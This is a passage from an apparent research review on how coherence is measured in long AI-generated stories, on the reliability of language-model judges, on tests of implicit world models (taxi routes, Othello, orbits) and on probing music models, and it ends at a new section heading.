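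A simpler program that checked every pair of sentences for contradictions did hardly better than chance, even on the short stories, and almost never located the right passage. Sentences that conflict in isolation can be compatible in a story, for example because a character is lying or time has passed.

Ahuja and colleagues also used their best detector to look for plot holes in stories that models had summarized or retold. It flagged 31% of the original fairy tales in one set and at least 45% of their summaries. In another set, it flagged 14% of the originals and between 27% and 53% of the modern retellings, depending on which model wrote them. The detector made many mistakes, so the differences are more informative than the rates. Some faults were clear. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep before he chases the prince, but a summary left out the waking and had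 the dragon chase the prince while still asleep.

These models are now outdated. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) inserted pairs of contradictory statements into stories of up to about 100,000 words. A recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, detected all 120 pairs, including some in which the two statements were about 101,000 words apart. A weaker model's detection rate dropped from 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000. But the inserted statements were explicit and conspicuous, so they were probably much easier to notice than a contradiction that is part of the plot.

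### Counting contradictions in generated stories

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked models to write up to 2,000 stories each, usually with a target of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model, o4-mini, searched the stories for 19 types of error and had to quote the passages that clashed. These are some of the results:

| Writer | Average length in words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
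| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were only about a seventh as long. Dividing errors by length partly corrects for this, but it can't show whether GPT-4o would have stayed equally consistent over 9,000 words.

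Most errors concerned facts and details or the timeline. Conflicting statements about geography were the furthest apart, with an average gap of 31% of the story, or about 2,800 words in a story of 9,000. The average gap was 30% for conflicting dates, 25% for contradictions in what characters remembered, and only 5% for confusions of narrative perspective, such as a slip from "I" to "she". A reader who saw only a few hundred words at a time could therefore catch many of the slips in perspective but would miss most of the geographical errors.

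To check the detector, Li and colleagues had a model plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The detector found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found only 14% or 17% (the paper gives both figures). They received a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, so this is weak evidence about how well careful readers would do.

### From 10,000 to 100,000 words

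A detector that reads a whole novel at once may make long stories look more consistent than they are. When Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Pro check complete stories, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of about 20,000 words and 9.3 in stories of about 100,000. The rate per 10,000 words fell by half, although there was little reason to think that the longer stories were more consistent. The model had probably left many errors unlisted.

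They therefore had it check roughly the last 10,000 words against everything before them and report only the contradictions that appeared in those words. They compared two ways of writing a story chapter by chapter from an outline. In the first, the writing model works from a summary of the story so far and rewrites that summary after each chapter. In the second, it keeps a structured record of the characters, past events and unresolved promises to the reader, and can look up earlier chapters.

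The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model from OpenAI, were:

| Target length in words | Contradictions per 10,000 words, summary | Contradictions per 10,000 words, record | Writing quality out of 10, summary | Writing quality out of 10, record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 9.23 | 9.26 |
| 20,000 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 9.17 | 9.22 |
| 50,000 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 9.20 | 9.21 |
| 100,000 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 9.06 | 9.24 |

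DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model from the same family as the judge, rose from 9.2 to 11.8 with a summary and from 6.4 to 7.2 with a record. Some of the increase after 10,000 words may come from the method, because in the shortest stories the checked passage includes the opening chapters, which have little earlier text to contradict.

In one of Luna's novels, a summary introduced an error. Dr. Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961, but the summary later gives her birth year as approximately 1963, and chapter 38 gives her birth date as 6 February 1963. The record usually prevented such changes, but it could also preserve a mistake, as it did in another story with the wrong name for a bishop.

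Luna's error scores are much higher than GPT-5's 0.11 per 10,000 words. Even when Luna wrote a story in one go and Wan and Chen counted the number of error types present, as Li and colleagues had, it scored 5.4, nearly 50 times as high. Most of this gap is probably due to the different judge and instructions. In one trial, the same judge reported nearly three times as many errors when every chapter was explicitly marked as a target, and about the same share of them were correct. Such counts can be used to rank writers within a study, but comparing them between studies is risky.

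The absolute numbers are also too high. Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs of statements that did not conflict, and the judge reported six of them as the type of contradiction they were meant to resemble. It also reported each real planted contradiction under about four headings on average. The finding that a record helps is more secure, because both methods used the same prompts and outlines and were evaluated by the same judge.

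### A consistent story can still go nowhere

Global coherence involves both consistency and organization. A text is consistent if its parts can all be true together, and organized if they serve a whole, for example because an early scene sets up the ending. A diary in which someone gets up, eats breakfast and goes to work 300 times may contain no contradictions, but its parts don't build towards anything. The Sherlock Holmes stories contradict each other about where Dr. Watson was wounded in the war, but few readers would call them badly organized for that reason.

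Of the 19 error types that Li and colleagues used, abandoned plot elements come closest to organization. If a detective finds a locked box in chapter 2 and nobody mentions it again, the book doesn't contradict itself, but the box serves no purpose. Wan and Chen reported this type separately. In Luna's 100,000-word stories, the record reduced the other errors from 7.4 to 5.3 per 10,000 words, but abandoned plot elements stayed at 1.9, even though the record listed unresolved promises. In DeepSeek's stories, abandoned plot elements fell from 1.2 to 0.9.

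*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) measures consistency and development separately in interactive stories, where a player repeatedly chooses an action and the model continues the story. Consistency depends on how long the story goes before its first contradiction. Richness is 100√(QB), where Q measures how often something consequential happens and B measures how varied the developments are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A story with frequent developments that are nearly all of one kind (Q = 0.9, B = 0.2) scores 42, while a story with 0.55 on both scores 55, although the average of Q and B is the same.

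The experiment covered 12 models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 6,048 stories. Larger models in one family were better at keeping a story going, but not reliably better at consistency or richness. A separate planning step could make a model's stories richer without making them more consistent. On the consistency measure, the majority verdict of three model judges matched human labels about 86% of the time.

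A text can score highly for richness without being well organized. For example, a soap opera could have a birth, a betrayal and a fire in every episode but no coherent overall story.

| Test | Consistency | Organization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity grid | No | Only continuity between neighbouring sentences |
| Block shuffle test | Only if the new order creates a contradiction | Order of passages, with help from the joins |
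| Planted plot holes | Yes | No |
| Contradiction counts | Yes | Only through abandoned plot elements |
| *When Stories Evolve* | Yes | Amount and variety of development, but not its purpose |

### Language models as judges

Organization is hard to measure by counting, so researchers often ask a language model to rate it. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared such ratings with experts' judgements of reports, stories and other texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. Across 32 combinations of model and instructions, the models agreed with the experts 56% of the time on average, and the best combination reached 67%. Most tasks amounted to choosing the better of two texts, where guessing would be right about half the time.

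One task was to compare the structure of scientific surveys, which is close to judging organization. The results depended heavily on what else the judge received:

| Judge | No help | Scoring criteria | Reference material | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | 71% | 80% | 82% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 72% | 31% | 15% |

The lowest figures may partly reflect technical failures, because Chen, Dong and colleagues counted it as a wrong answer when the material was too long for the model. The surveys also covered only 41 topics. Even so, a researcher who used one of these models to rate structure could get very different results by adding a reference text.

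Long, tidy answers can mislead a model judge. One user asked how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation was uncertain. The reply ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly general background, with a few sentences on the actual problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Judges became less accurate on some tasks as the texts got longer, but on creative writing some judges did better with longer texts.

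A judge's choice can also depend on which text comes first. When Chen, Dong and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted its earlier choice 62% of the time, compared with 11% for Kimi-K2.6.

A language model asked to judge a particular quality may not measure that quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment on health conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of a scoring criterion without changing the answer. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 17% of pairs with Gemma and 32% with LLaMA, two families of open models. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been poor. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording the instructions affected ratings of coherence more than ratings of other qualities. Most of the extra instability came from the five-point scale used for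 coherence, so a simpler scale might help.

Wan and Chen's results show that a high writing-quality score is weak evidence that a long story is consistent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both scored quality and counted contradictions, and it could list a novel's errors when asked for them yet still give the novel nine out of ten. When Luna wrote from a summary, contradictions were about 40% more common at 100,000 words than at 10,000, while the quality score fell only from 9.23 to 9.06. The quality criteria varied with the story prompt and did not necessarily mention consistency, so these scores don't prove that the judge ignored its instructions.

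Some evaluations never show the judge the whole text. In one version of the evaluation in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025), the model scores "Plot and Structure" from a plot summary, a character analysis and some excerpts. A summary lets a judge consider an entire book, but it may leave out the scene that explains the ending, as with the sleeping dragon, or hide a plot hole. Human raters have the same difficulty with books. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people rated AI-written books averaging 49,000 words from five sampled passages each. Their agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

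Ratings by language models may be more useful for comparing systems than for judging a particular story. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that they correlate well with human ratings when ranking story generators, because errors on single stories partly average out. The correlation is moderate to weak for individual stories. Averaging won't remove a bias that consistently favours one system, such as a preference for long answers.

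The most direct way to check a judge is to damage a text and see whether the score falls. *LongEval* (2025) replaced between 10% and 90% of the sections in generated scientific papers with sections from other generated texts. The judge's score for following the requested content dropped from 88% to 52%, which is still high for a paper made up mostly of sections from other texts. Replacing sections also changes what a text is about, so a judge could detect the damage by checking each section against the instructions, without relating the sections to one another.

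*BabelJudge* (2026) describes two further checks. Shuffling an answer's sentences tests whether a judge is sensitive to order, and padding the answer with repeated sentences tests whether the judge prefers length. A test of organization should damage the structure but leave every sentence and fact intact. For example, researchers could take a detective novel and move the chapter that reveals the murderer to before the detective starts to investigate, adjusting the joins to avoid contradictions. A judge that measures organization should lower its score for structure much more than its score for prose.

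## Testing whether valid steps come from one consistent model of the domain

Researchers who look for contradictions in stories have to rely on fallible judges, because nobody can list everything that is true in the world of a novel. Street maps and board games have exact rules, so a program can check every move. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used these domains to study a model's implicit world model, which is the picture of a domain that its outputs, taken together, imply. They found models whose moves were nearly always legal but did not fit any sensible map.

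### Why checking the next move is not enough

A finite automaton describes a domain as a set of states, with rules for which moves are legal in each state and where each move leads. On a street map, the states are junctions and the moves are turns. In a board game, each position of the pieces is a state.

Checking whether a model's next move is legal, given the moves so far, can reveal little about whether the model keeps track of the board. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect Four. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

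They also prove that a model has recovered the whole automaton if it gets the set of legal next moves exactly right after every possible history. Near-perfect accuracy does not guarantee this.

Their own test uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, which implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. For example, a taxi at a given junction can take the same routes from there no matter how it arrived. If two histories lead to different states, some continuation is legal after only one of them, but that continuation may be many moves long.

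### Compression and distinction on a map of four junctions

Imagine a straight two-way street with four junctions, A, B, C and D, from west to east. Every ride starts at A.

| Junction | Legal next moves |
| --- | --- |
| A | East |
| B | East, west |
| C | East, west |
| D | West |

B and C allow the same two next moves, so telling them apart takes a sequence of two moves. Going east twice is legal from B but runs off the end of the street from C.

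Vafa and colleagues count a model as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a small threshold, which was 1% in the taxi experiment. They then calculate two kinds of score:

- **Distinction** compares histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after one history and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct.
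- **Compression** compares histories that lead to the same state. A pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both, and 0 if the researchers find one that it accepts after only one of them.

Suppose a model counts junctions correctly while the taxi keeps going east, but loses count once the taxi turns round and accepts every move after that. The histories E and EE lead to B and C. Three continuations of up to four moves are legal from B but become illegal from C only at the last move: EE, EWEE and WEEE. Each therefore distinguishes B from C. The model correctly accepts EE from B and rejects it from C, but it accepts the other two from both junctions because they involve turning round. Its recall is one third because it makes one of the three distinctions, and its precision is 1 because that distinction is correct.

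The histories E and EEW both lead to B, but the model miscounts after EEW and accepts EEE, which it rejects after E. This pair therefore scores 0 for compression. A program that accepted every move after every history would score 1 for compression but 0 for distinction recall, so researchers need both measures.

### The Manhattan taxi experiment

The taxi experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". The researchers trained separate transformers on shortest routes, shortest routes with simulated traffic, and random walks.

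| Training routes | Legal next moves | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores for legal moves are rounded, and no model was perfect. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of journeys not in its training data.

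The shortest-route model's low distinction recall may be partly due to the fact that shortest routes never double back. The model can therefore give a legal U-turn a probability below 1%, which the test counts as a rejection. This explanation doesn't apply to the random-route model, which failed the compression test for half of the states even though it scored 100% when the researchers checked continuations of only one move.

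The compression test is also very strict. It samples 30 continuations and fails the pair if any move in them falls below the threshold. If the continuations averaged 30 moves and below-threshold moves occurred independently, a rate of about one in 1,300 moves would lower the score to 0.5.

Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each model's routes implied. Their program placed the junctions correctly and followed each route, adding real streets as long as the turns were legal. At an illegal turn, it added a new street, choosing the one that let the route continue legally for longest. The map built from 6,400 of the random-route model's routes had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. The researchers also added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one,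 so the model's mistakes were not just random.

### Forcing detours

A model with an accurate map should be able to recover from a detour. Vafa and colleagues had each model generate routes, but sometimes replaced its move with another legal one that still left a route to the destination. Random detours used any legal move, and adversarial detours used the legal move that the model ranked lowest. The table shows the percentage of valid routes.

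| Chance of a detour at each move | Shortest-route model, random detours | Random-route model, random detours | Random-route model, adversarial detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 99 | 100 |
| 10% | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 97 | 93 |
| 75% | 0 | 74 | 51 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged nearly 40 moves, so a 1% chance of a detour at each move would affect about a third of journeys. The success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that the shortest-route model failed almost every time it had to take a detour.

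Besides more varied routes, the random-route model had about 40 times as much training data as the shortest-route model and 17 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). But the model trained on routes with simulated traffic was as large as the random-route model and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route model, and it did no better than the shortest-route model. The variety of the routes therefore probably matters more than the size of the model or its training data.

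### Othello and logic puzzles

Training on random examples also helped in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When each turn had a 10% chance of a forced move, 5% of the championship model's games stayed legal, compared with 97% of the synthetic model's. Keyon Vafa explains in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that random players would in theory show a model the full set of moves, including bad ones that champions avoid.

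Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that fit the clues so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating, but it scored only 0.21 for compression. The highest compression score was 0.53, from a version of Qwen 1.5.

Random errors could explain much of GPT-4's result. Each compression test asked about the same five further statements after each of two equivalent sets of clues, and any disagreement between the two sets of answers counted as failure. A model that answered each question correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 0.21 even if it had no systematic misunderstanding of the seating. These language models are also outdated, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

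### A bad map or a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute the original explanation of the taxi failures. They examined the random-route model's internal activity and found a distinct pattern for nearly every junction. When they edited the activity to match a different junction, the model's next move usually suited the new position. They conclude that the model has a highly accurate map but sometimes fails to track its position on it.

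This happened mostly on journeys unlike those in training. The test destinations were a median of 32 moves away, compared with nine in training. The signal for the taxi's position became especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These cases made up 0.1% of positions on ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test.

A model with a perfect map could also produce impossible streets if it lost track of its location. If it continued as if it were a few blocks away, its next turns would fit the streets there, and the map-drawing program would join the two places with a street that does not exist. Random errors in single turns would rarely have this effect, so the comparison with random errors does not rule out this explanation.

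Beckmann and colleagues found a similar problem with the compression measure. In all 146 pairs of histories they inspected, including 94 that failed the test, the model's activity matched the correct junction at the end of both histories. The failures arose later, during the long continuations. When the researchers kept the histories the same but moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A model can therefore get a low compression score even if it recognizes that two histories lead to the same place.

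Artificially strengthening the position signal raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with detours from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, but many failures remained. Anyone trying to fix such failures needs to know whether the model has a bad map or loses track of its position on a good one. The shortest-route model seems to have had a bad map, since Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of junctions from its activity.

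Training can also encourage a model to keep a compact summary of its position. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer so that its next internal state is predictable from its current state and the next move. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small random-route models and found that, with this method, streets could be identified from the internal activity with 95% accuracy, up from 82%, but compression improved only from 0.52 to 0.56.

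*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies forced moves to chess, with an adversary playing legal moves chosen to lead the model into an illegal reply. This test needs no probability threshold and does not penalize a model for ignoring legal moves that a good player would never make.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models apply what they have learned about a domain to new tasks. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some guesses over others when the data leave several possibilities open. Their inductive bias probe would work like this on the four-junction street:

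1. Give each junction a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, on a small set of histories labelled according to where they end.
3. Ask it to label new histories.
4. Start again from the original model with new random labels, and repeat this many times.

A model that generalizes by junction should give the same label to any two histories that end at B, even if that label is wrong. It should often give different labels to a history that ends at B and one that ends at C. The probe scores these two tendencies separately, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect.

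Vafa and colleagues tested models on streets like this one, with up to five positions and an extra move for staying put. With five, a transformer's top choice was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different states. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running summary at every step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The models tended to merge states that allow the same next moves, such as B and C. Beckmann and colleagues found similar merging inside the taxi model and argue that it can be useful. If a model treats two junctions with the same exits as one, its next turn will still be legal.

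The Othello results suggest some caution about the probe, which evidently missed something useful that a transformer had learned about the board. Training the transformer on Othello games left its same-state score almost unchanged (0.71 before and 0.70 after) and lowered its different-state score from 0.84 to 0.62. But the same training raised its accuracy on a new task, judging which player had more pieces, from 75% to 96%.

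### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the best-known experiment in the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million sequences of planets' positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. The probe used labels that depended only on these quantities, and the model's guesses did not follow them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance.

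These formulas summarize poor predictions, and the model need not calculate anything like them. However, the same search did recover Newton's law when the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

Yuan and Liu (2026) show in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* why accurate prediction does not always identify a law. Suppose one force weakens with the square of the distance and another grows in proportion to the distance. If both produce an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1, an object with the right sideways speed will follow the same circle under either force, so even an endless, perfect recording of that orbit cannot distinguish the two laws. Releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2 would distinguish them, because its initial acceleration would be ¼ under the first law and 2 under the second.

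This ambiguity is unlikely to explain the transformer's failure, because its training data included elongated orbits. The distance from the star changes over such an orbit, so the data contained evidence about how force varies with distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model received the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the model had no information about which bins were neighbours. In a simpler version of the task, Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, with some noise added during training to make the model more robust. The number of past positions available to the model then determined what it learned:

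| Past positions available | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

These values show how accurately the researchers could read each quantity from the model's internal activity. The model seems to calculate forces, as Newton did, when given only two positions, and to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, when given 100. The 100-position version predicted orbits better. Fitting an ellipse is also a coherent way to model orbits, so failing to find Newton's law in a model does not by itself show that it relies on a collection of unrelated tricks.

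In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to the fine-tuning. When they repeated the orbit experiment, a simple readout from the unaltered model had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force in unfamiliar systems. After fine-tuning, the model's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, and they argue that training on such narrow data erased information about speed and distance.

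This is a good reason not to treat poor force predictions as proof that the original model had no information about force. But being able to read force from the model does not show that it used Newton's law, since Liu and colleagues could read force fairly well even from a model that seemed to fit ellipses. Internò and colleagues tested what information was available inside the model, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how it generalized after further training.

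### Is a patchwork good enough?

If a model gives good directions, a passenger may not care whether its routes come from one coherent map. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that the most robust test of a world model is how useful it is for the task at hand. By that standard, the shortest-route model did very well on ordinary journeys.

It is hard to know in advance where the model will stop working. Wrong turns are a normal part of driving, but a single one usually made this model fail, and a test set of ordinary shortest routes would not have revealed the problem. This is shallow competence, meaning good performance that relies on local regularities and fails when a task depends on the overall structure.

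Another reply is that small models trained only on turns or coordinates may not represent frontier systems, which learn from far more varied material. Many frontier systems can also reason step by step or look up a map. Vafa and colleagues tested three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on the orbit task. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model the positions and ten of the 450 force values, and most of the model's predictions were poor. But they did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

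The small models produced nearly perfect next steps but still failed seriously elsewhere. These results don't establish how common this is in frontier systems, which would need to be tested separately.

### A version for keys and musical form

All these tests need a known ground truth. The compression and distinction measures require someone to know when two histories lead to the same state, and the inductive bias probe requires a candidate world model to test against. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

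The imaginary pieces that open in one of twelve keys and must close in the same key would meet this requirement. Their state includes the home key and the current key. To test compression, researchers could give a model two different openings in C major that both move to G major, and check that it accepts the same endings after each. To test distinction, they could use openings in C and D major followed by the same long passage in G. The next chord could be the same in both, so the shortest continuation that separated these histories would have to reach the final key. This comparison would be locally matched, like the one with the Bach chorales, but it would test a model instead of a listener.

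Researchers could force a detour by replacing a few chords so that a piece in C major moved to the remote key of F sharp major, then let the model continue and see whether the music returned to C. For the inductive bias probe, they could give each home key a random label and fine-tune the model on passages that had moved away from their home key. If the model generalized by home key, it would give new pieces with the same home key the same label.

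For a piece in AABA form, the state would also have to include the tune of section A, because the last section must repeat it. Researchers would only need a rule for deciding whether two openings require the same return, not a list of all the possible tunes, of which there are about 430 million for eight notes on twelve tones.

Real music has no such strict rule. Composers can end in another key or vary a theme when it returns, so an unexpected ending is not an illegal move. Researchers could train models on artificial pieces with strict rules, but this would mainly show what a given kind of model can learn. For generators trained on real songs, they could measure how much more likely an ending in C is after an opening in C than after one in D, and compare this with the difference in human music. If a company does not release its model's probabilities, they could generate many endings from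 each opening and count how many are in C.

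## Looking inside models and asking them questions

Researchers can see from a model's outputs that it returns to the home key, but not how it does so. To find out how, they can examine the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network computes as it processes an input. Beckmann and colleagues read a taxi's position from the activations of a model that generated routes. If a model can hold a conversation, researchers can also ask it questions, though its answers do not always match its internal computations.

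### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. To test whether a music generator keeps a record of the home key, researchers could run it on thousands of pieces and save its activations two minutes into each one. They would train a probe to predict the opening key from most of these activations, then test it on the rest. Guessing among twelve keys would be right about 8% of the time, so a score of 90% would show that the activations contain information about the key.

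It would not show that the model had worked out the key or made any use of it. Several controls would help:

- Train the same kind of probe on simple measurements of the sound. If it does just as well, the model may have added nothing.
- Train it on the activations of a network with random weights. A high score there would mean that the probe itself is doing most of the work.
- Use pieces that open in different keys but share the same second minute. Most music stays close to its home key, so otherwise the probe could guess the key from the latest notes.
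- Change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations requires changing those activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later numbers, but the task needs no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for rhymed verse. A position in the text may contain unusually clear information about the coming rhyme, but it counts as a causally active planning site only if swapping in activations from a different rhyme redirects the output.

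### What music generators encode

*Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (Wei, Freeman et al., 2024) probed two generators, Jukebox and MusicGen, with synthetic clips trimmed to four seconds. Each set of clips isolated one musical property. The chord clips, for example, used 92 instruments, so a probe could not succeed by recognizing a particular sound. The paper also trained probes on standard audio measurements, such as the energy at each pitch.

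The table gives the share of correct answers, except for tempo, where it gives R² (1 is perfect).

| Property | Guessing | Jukebox | MusicGen, small version | Audio measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note name | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Type of chord | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Type of scale | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Chord progression | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Time signature | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
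| Tempo | – | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that notes, chords and scales can be read from the sound almost as well without a generator, so the models' high scores on them are less impressive than they seem. The models had a clearer advantage on chord progressions and time signatures, which depend on how events follow one another.

These experiments did not test tonal closure. Four seconds is too short for that, and Wei and colleagues tested for the type of scale rather than the key, so a C major scale and an F sharp major scale had the same correct answer. They also did not change the activations to see whether the music would change.

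Another limit of probing is that it can find only the concepts researchers already know to look for, as *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) points out. It also doesn't reveal much about how a model arranges what it encodes, such as whether notes an octave apart lie close together. *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (2026) notes that few studies of music models have examined this.

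### Probing for sections and phrases

In *Do Foundational Audio Encoders Understand Music Structure?*, Toyama, Zhong and colleagues (2025) looked for larger units in 11 types of audio encoder, networks that turn recordings into numerical descriptions for other programs to use. Encoders do not compose, but MusicGen uses a version of one of them, EnCodec, to convert sound into tokens.

A linear probe had to find the section boundaries in 912 songs and label each moment as verse, chorus, bridge and so on. It judged each moment from the encoder's description of that moment alone, so any knowledge of the surrounding music had to come from the encoder. These are some of the results, using the better of two ways of preparing the descriptions:

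| Encoder | Length of training clips | Boundaries within 3 seconds (F-measure) | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MusicFM | 30 seconds | 64% | 68% |
| AudioMAE, trained on music | 5 seconds | 65% | 61% |
| MERT, large version | 5 seconds | 58% | 64% |
| EnCodec, trained on music | 1 second | 43% | 52% |

AudioMAE found boundaries as well as MusicFM with a sixth of the context, which suggests that finding boundaries depends mostly on local information. MusicFM was better at labelling sections, and Toyama and colleagues think its longer context helped, but the encoders also differed in training data and design. A chorus is often louder and fuller than a verse, so a probe could label it from an encoder's output even if that output held no information about the previous chorus, which is often more than 30 seconds away.

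In *Helping Music Co-Creation Agents 'Listen' Well*, Hawley trained a small model without labels on images of scores, with time on the horizontal axis and pitch on the vertical. The model processes four bars at once, at six levels of detail. Phrase boundaries were easiest to read from the coarser levels and note density from the finest, so the levels correspond roughly to musical timescales.

The information about phrases was weak, though. Given one window centred near a phrase boundary and one centred elsewhere, the probe ranked them correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A general image model scored 57%.

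At first, a probe identified the key only 16% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. After Hawley also trained the model to recognize chords, this rose to 70%, although the model never received key labels. A low probe score can therefore reflect a model's training, and doesn't show that its design prevents it from learning more. But the probe tested for the key of a four-bar window, which the music in those bars largely determines. It did not test whether the model remembered a home key after the music had left it.

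Some evidence also suggests that context affects audio models and listeners in similar ways. Asthagiri and Loui report in *Generative Models Reveal Rhythmic Timescales in Music Listening* that a generative audio model's activations matched listeners' brain activity more closely when the model had more context. But the match was at multiples of the beat, which are much shorter than the sections of a song.

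### Changing the board inside an Othello model

The classic causal experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of legal moves and never showed it a board. They then trained a probe to classify each square as empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 2% of the time, compared with about 26% for a probe on a network with random weights.

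The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe would read a disc as the opposite colour. The model's next moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. This is strong evidence that the model used its record of the board to choose moves.

They used a small neural network as their probe because a simpler linear probe did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe worked well when it classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The model had recorded each disc relative to the player whose turn it was.

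A music probe could fail for a similar reason. A generator might record that the music is now a fifth above the home key without recording that the home key is C. Researchers who looked only for the names of home keys could miss this information, even though it would be enough for the generator to return to the home key.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

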